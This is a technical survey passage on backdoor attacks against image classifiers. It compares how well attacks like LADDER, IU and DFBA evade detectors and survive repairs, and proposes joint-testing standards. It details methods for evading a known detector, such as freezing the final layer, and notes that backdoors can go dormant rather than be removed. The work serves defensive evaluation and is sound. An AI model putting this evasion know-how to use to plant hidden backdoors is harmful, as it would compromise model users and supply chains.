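Most proofs of undetectability don't cover persistence, and the one that does describes a network that gradient descent could hardly train. For networks in ordinary use, the evidence that one backdoor can achieve all three goals comes from experiments. Papers often report a separate experiment for each goal, so the attacker can use a different version of the attack in each.

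### What a joint test has to hold fixed

Suppose an attacker can produce several versions $v$ of a backdoor. Let $S(v)$ be stealth, measured as one minus the best detector's distinguishing advantage. Let $P(v)$ be persistence, measured as the lowest ASR that any repair leaves within the accuracy budget. Then

$$\max_v\,\min\{S(v),P(v)\}\ \le\ \min\{\max_v S(v),\ \max_v P(v)\}$$

Tuning one version of an attack against detectors and another against repairs, then reporting each version's better score, can overstate what any single version achieves. Suppose one version scores 0.9 for stealth and 0.2 for persistence, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. Reporting only the best score for each goal suggests an attack that reaches at least 0.8 on both, but neither version scores above 0.3 on its weaker goal.

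A fair test runs every detector and every repair on whatever the attacker hands over, which is one set of weights for a supply-chain attacker and the poisoned dataset for a data poisoner. In the second case, the tester can train several networks as long as the poisoned pictures stay the same.

The tester should also fix the accuracy budget in advance and judge the attack by the most effective detector and repair. Several training runs are necessary because results can vary. If the ASR after repair has a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, reporting the best of five overstates the mean ASR by about 17 points on average. The defender should know how the attack works, though not the trigger, because otherwise the test only shows that the attack beats defences designed before it existed.

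Among the attacks covered so far, Grond comes closest to having been tested against all three goals, because Xu and Koffas ran both detectors and repair methods on models made with the same recipe. They also designed defences against Grond. The experiments on P-Trojan's persistence included no detectors, and the theorem behind Sparse Backdoor doesn't cover repair.

### LADDER survives image processing, not repair

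*LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a data-poisoning attack that pursues several goals at once. The attack treats an image as a sum of waves, where slow waves carry broad areas of light and dark and fast waves carry fine detail. It uses an evolutionary search to look for a slight change to a few slow waves that gives a high ASR, is hard to see and survives image processing.

Liu and colleagues used random noise as the trigger and showed that these aims conflict. Faint high-frequency noise had an ASR of 100%, but only 31% after processing such as blurring or compression. Equally faint low-frequency noise had an ASR of 86%, and 82% after processing. Making the low-frequency noise four times as strong raised these figures to 99% and 97%, so an attacker can make the trigger more reliable by making it more visible.

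The finished trigger is faint, changing CIFAR-10 pixel values by about 1.5 levels out of 255 on average. Its ASR was above 99% on all five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by 0.23 points on average.

LADDER's "robustness" of 90.23% is the average ASR after eight kinds of image processing, so it measures the trigger's robustness rather than the backdoor's persistence. It is an imperfect test even of the trigger, because seven of the eight operations lowered clean accuracy by at least 12 points, which no defender would accept. The eighth, light JPEG compression, lowered it by 1.1 points and left an ASR of 89.86%.

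Repairing the model gave very different results. Liu and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 against three methods. FIP purifies a model using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive its outputs are to each weight. MM-BD looks for a class whose score can rise unusually far above the others, and includes its own repair. MOTH adds a training step that pushes the classes further apart. The table gives the ASR after repair, in per cent, for six of the attacks:

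| Attack | FIP | MM-BD | MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Blend | 0.4 | 10.8 | 82.5 |
| WaNet | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| SIG | 0.9 | 82.2 | 65.8 |
| Narcissus, with false labels | 9.9 | 98.3 | 9.8 |
| LADDER | 10.4 | 94.9 | 0.8 |

Six of the nine attacks kept an ASR above 80% after at least one repair, so each could have looked persistent in a paper that covered only that repair. None kept an ASR above 15.3% after FIP.

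FIP lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 9.1 points depending on the attack, and each of the three repairs lowered the LADDER model's clean accuracy by 3.2 points. At these settings, a defender who would accept a drop of at most two points couldn't have used any of them on LADDER, though milder settings might have worked.

But LADDER's attacker only poisons data, so the defender also controls training and can use methods that learn a clean model from a poisoned dataset. CBD left LADDER with an ASR of 5.2% and raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points, while ASD left it with an ASR of 25.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. LADDER is therefore not persistent by the worst-case standard, even with a tight budget. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that defences with access to the model or its training weaken the attack.

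LADDER did better against detectors. Neural Cleanse scored it below the threshold of 2 on all five datasets, and STRIP could hardly separate triggered pictures from clean ones on the three datasets shown. Liu and colleagues also propose a detector for their own attack, which measures how quickly a picture's energy falls from low to high frequencies. The average slope was −1.89 for clean pictures and −1.82 for triggered ones, but the standard deviation across pictures was 0.38. If the slopes are normally distributed, the AUC for a single picture is only about 0.55, so this detector isn't much of a threat to the attacker.

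### A faint trigger for every class

The universal backdoor that Schneider and colleagues planted in ImageNet models used visible triggers. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each of the 1,000 classes its own faint trigger. A network that uses the similarities between classes generates all the triggers together, so that learning one helps the victim's model learn the triggers for similar classes. The attacker can change training pictures and labels but doesn't control training.

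With only two poisoned pictures per class, the ASR was 72.0%, compared with 0.4% for the earlier attack. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.05 points of a clean model's 69.71% on average. The main results for a ResNet-18 were:

| Poisoned pictures per class | ASR before repair (%) | Lowest ASR after repair (%) | AUC of STRIP | AUC of IBD-PSC | BARBIE violations (5 means backdoored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
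| 2 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 5 | 85.8 | 81.1 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 84.3 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 4 |

This is closer to a joint test than LADDER's, since every column uses the same poisoning rates and the repairs had a stated budget of two points and 1% of the training data. The paper's summary loses some of that by combining figures from two settings, an ASR of up to 91.3% and a poisoning rate as low as 0.16%. The 91.3% ASR came from poisoning eight pictures per class (0.62%), and the ASR is about 20 points lower with two pictures per class (0.16%).

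Raising the poisoning rate made the backdoor more reliable without lowering clean accuracy, but brought the model closer to BARBIE's limit. The rise from two violations to four fits the expected trade-off, though it is weak evidence because the table appears to describe only one model at each rate.

At the lowest poisoning rate, IBD-PSC's AUC was 0.27. Lin and colleagues call the attack undetectable by IBD-PSC at that rate, but as with Grond, an AUC this far below 0.5 means that the scores separate triggered pictures from clean ones in the reverse direction. Reversing the ranking wouldn't be enough to fix this, because with this attack the direction also changes with the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know.

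The evidence for persistence has two gaps. The repairs tested were plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation, which often fail against ordinary backdoors too. The main results also leave out the trigger's ASR on a clean model. As with Grond, the attacker optimises the triggers on a clean network, here a ResNet-18 like the victim's, so some of the 72% may not come from a backdoor. On a vision transformer, two pictures per class gave an ASR of 5.1%, while eight gave 75.4%. The triggers alone therefore do little to a transformer, and most of its ASR at the higher rate must be learned. The learned share could be much lower on a ResNet-18.

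The triggers are also only relatively imperceptible. At the standard setting, they change pixel values by about 8 levels out of 255 on average, five times as much as LADDER's. Lin and colleagues found that fainter triggers had a lower ASR.

### LOTUS and the limits of trigger inversion

*LOTUS* (2024) divides pictures into groups, gives each group its own trigger, and trains the model so that each trigger works only on its own group. This undermines a basic assumption of Neural Cleanse, which searches for one small change that sends every picture to the target class. With four equal groups, for instance, each trigger would work on only a quarter of all pictures, so the search would reject it.

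The attacker must control training and must identify a picture's group before choosing a trigger. The paper reports that the attack has a high ASR and evades and withstands state-of-the-art defences. These claims shouldn't carry much weight until someone else tests them. A detector that doesn't look for triggers would be an especially useful test, since splitting the trigger gives no obvious protection against it.

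### How much passing a detector proves

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, built such a detector, called DFBScanner. It reads only the weights of the final layer, which turns a picture's features into a score for each class. Let $f$ be the features of a clean picture and $\delta$ the change that the trigger makes to them. For the target class $t$ to beat another class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$, the final layer must satisfy

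$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot f+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)\ge\Delta$$

where $w$ and $b$ are each class's weights and bias. Training can meet this condition by raising $w_t$ along $\delta$ or by raising $b_t$, and both leave the target class looking different from the others. DFBScanner computes up to 62 statistics of each class's weights and bias, and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models. It needs no pictures and takes about a millisecond.

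Yu and colleagues compared it with other detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, most of which they built with BackdoorBench, a public toolkit for running backdoor attacks and defences under common settings. The models covered four datasets, 12 types of network and ten main attacks:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (%) | Clean models flagged (%) | Distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
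| Neural Cleanse | 58 | 14 | 0.45 |
| FeatureRE | 44 | 13 | 0.31 |
| MM-BD | 39 | 21 | 0.17 |
| BARBIE | 88 | 59 | 0.29 |
| DQ (average final-layer weight) | 64 | 11 | 0.53 |
| DFBScanner | 97 | 1 | 0.96 |

(Yu and colleagues print an overall figure of 45% for Neural Cleanse, but their results for the separate datasets add up to 58%.)

These results weaken many claims of stealth. MM-BD missed 61% of fairly ordinary backdoors, so its failure to detect *IU* is little evidence that *IU* is stealthy. Even a test with five detectors shows little about stealth if all five are weak.

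DFBScanner's reported results probably overstate how well it detects backdoors. Its thresholds and statistics were chosen using 864 backdoored and 160 clean models of the same types, and the standard poisoning rate was 10%, far above the rates in *IU*. It was also weaker on some networks, catching 66% of backdoors in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It did catch all 120 models in which the trigger moved each class to the next one, so a backdoor with many target classes can still be detected.

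DFBA, a data-free backdoor attack on the supply chain, edits a finished model's weights without any training data. It can plant a backdoor in a 200-class model in 73 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues made 64 DFBA models, half with ResNet18 and half with VGG16. DFBScanner flagged all 64 and none of the clean models. DQ flagged all the ResNet18 models but only one of the VGG16 models. MM-BD flagged two of the backdoored models and ten clean ones. Someone who had tested DFBA only with MM-BD, or only on VGG16 with DQ, would have concluded that it was undetectable.

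DFBA does no better on persistence, since repairs in Xu and Koffas's tests cut its ASR below 10%. Here is how it compares with the two data-poisoning attacks:

| | LADDER | IU | DFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pictures and labels, 5% of the data | Pictures and labels, 0.16% to 0.86% of the data | The finished model's weights |
| Clean accuracy lost | 0.23 points on average | Almost none | No figure in Yu and colleagues' retest |
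| Detectors it passed | Neural Cleanse, STRIP | STRIP, Scale-up, BARBIE, MM-BD | MM-BD; DQ on a VGG16 |
| Detectors that found it | None of those listed above | IBD-PSC, in part | DFBScanner; DQ on a ResNet18 |
| Repairs it survived | Fine-pruning, MM-BD's repair | Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation | None in Xu and Koffas's worst-case comparison |
| Defences that stopped it | FIP, MOTH, ASD, CBD, DBD | None of the three repairs tested | Repairs in Xu and Koffas's tests |

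*IU* has the best record of the three, but it also faced the weakest repairs.

DFBScanner also caught all 44 models with Adaptive-Patch, the attack that Qi and colleagues designed to hide its poisoned data from SPECTRE. Hiding the data therefore didn't prevent DFBScanner from detecting the backdoor in the trained model. However, Qi and colleagues used very few mislabelled pictures, and if Yu and colleagues kept their standard rate of 10%, they tested a version trained on many more.

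### The price of evading a known detector

Yu and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade DFBScanner. One method penalises any class whose final-layer weights or bias differ from the average. The other takes the final layer from a clean model and freezes it, so that only the earlier layers can learn the backdoor. In the inequality above, freezing the layer fixes $w$ and $b$, so training has to find a $\delta$ that works with them.

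| Dataset and method | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in ASR (points) | Backdoored models flagged (%) | Clean models flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, penalty | −1.44 | −2.74 | 65.0 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen layer | −2.73 | −9.38 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| Traffic signs, penalty | −1.24 | −2.19 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, frozen layer | −2.25 | −7.92 | 2.5 | 0 |

This is a clear measurement of what an attacker who knows the detector gives up for stealth. Near-complete evasion lowered clean accuracy by more than two points and ASR by eight or nine, while partial evasion lowered clean accuracy by about half as much. A buyer who knew the normal accuracy could just about notice the larger drop in clean accuracy with 500 test images.

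These losses are probably upper limits, because both methods are simple and a more careful attacker might lose less. They also apply to only one detector. Yu and colleagues suggest inspecting earlier layers when the final one looks clean, and an attacker would then have to evade both inspections. They didn't repair the evasive models, so nobody knows whether the backdoors that escaped the scanner would have survived fine-tuning.

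### Newer repairs and what they cost

Several recent repairs try to estimate the trigger's effect inside the network. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, compute, for each class $k$, the smallest shift in the last layer's input that would send every clean picture to that class:

$$s_k=\arg\min_s\tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad(w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s)\ge0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

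Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of clean picture $i$. The class with an abnormally small shift is the suspected target, much as in Neural Cleanse. The defender then adds that shift to the features and fine-tunes the model to still give the right answer, which should also correct its answers on triggered pictures.

They tested this repair and eight others on six older attacks, giving each defender 5% of the training data. Some results for a ResNet-18, averaged over the attacks:

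| Repair | CIFAR-10: accuracy lost (points) | CIFAR-10: mean ASR (%) | CIFAR-10: highest ASR (%) | Traffic signs: accuracy lost (points) | Traffic signs: mean ASR (%) | Traffic signs: highest ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | −0.3 | 34.1 | 100 |
| FST | 0.3 | 39.9 | 100 | 4.6 | 35.5 | 100 |
| SAU (fine-tuning on adversarial pictures) | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
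| Iwahana and colleagues' repair | 1.5 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

Defences, like attacks, can do worse in independent tests. FT-SAM defeated all ten attacks in Xu and Koffas's table, but here it left a plain patch backdoor on traffic signs with an ASR of 100%. FST left an ASR of at most 3.1% in Min and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, but here it left BadNets at 100% on the same dataset. When an attack survives one of these defences in one setting, the setting may therefore be the reason.

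SAU removed the backdoors most thoroughly, but on CIFAR-10 it would have exceeded a two-point limit on lost clean accuracy. Iwahana and colleagues' repair mostly stayed within that limit on small images. However, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 to 5.7 points on Tiny ImageNet against BadNets, Blend and a third attack, and by an average of 2.8 points on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10.

The main experiments by Iwahana and colleagues include none of the attacks that claim to meet all three goals. *IU* would be a hard case because the repair assumes that one class has an unusually small shift, which may not hold if all 1,000 classes are targets. They leave backdoors with several target classes to future work.

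*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) returns to pruning because fine-tuning loses more of its effectiveness than pruning does when the defender has few clean pictures. The method learns which channels to delete by checking two versions of the network. One version removes the suspected backdoor channels and should still classify clean pictures. The other keeps those channels but removes ones the ordinary task needs, and should still respond to a reconstructed trigger. Most channels can stay in both versions.

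The method reportedly outperforms earlier pruning methods and is competitive with the best fine-tuning. But it works only if some channels matter more to the backdoor than to ordinary classification. Grond and Venom try to avoid creating such channels, so they would test the method better than another patch trigger would.

### When a repaired model counts as clean

The repair results for LADDER and *IU* are ASRs for the original trigger, measured straight after the repair. In Zhu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a slightly altered trigger often reactivated the backdoor in repaired models. The results therefore don't show whether a repair removed the backdoor or only made it dormant, even when it left LADDER with an ASR of 0.8%.

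A joint test can allow for this by searching for a working trigger in the repaired model $\theta'$ and running the same search on a clean model $\theta_c$:

$$P_{\text{dormant}}=\text{ASR}_{\text{search}}(\theta')-\text{ASR}_{\text{search}}(\theta_c)$$

This difference averaged about 18 points in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Reporting it could change which attacks look persistent. An attack with a low ASR after repair but a large difference is more useful to an attacker than the usual tables show, provided the attacker can still query the repaired model or obtain a copy of it.

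The tester should also repeat the measurements after the kind of training the owner is likely to do next, since fine-tuning after pruning partly restored Jin and colleagues' backdoor.

A model with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered pictures. Dunnett and colleagues note that fine-tuning often stops the model from choosing the attacker's label without restoring the right one. A repaired traffic-sign model might no longer read a triggered stop sign as a speed limit but still fail to recognise it as a stop sign, so the backdoor still works for an attacker who only wants the car not to stop.
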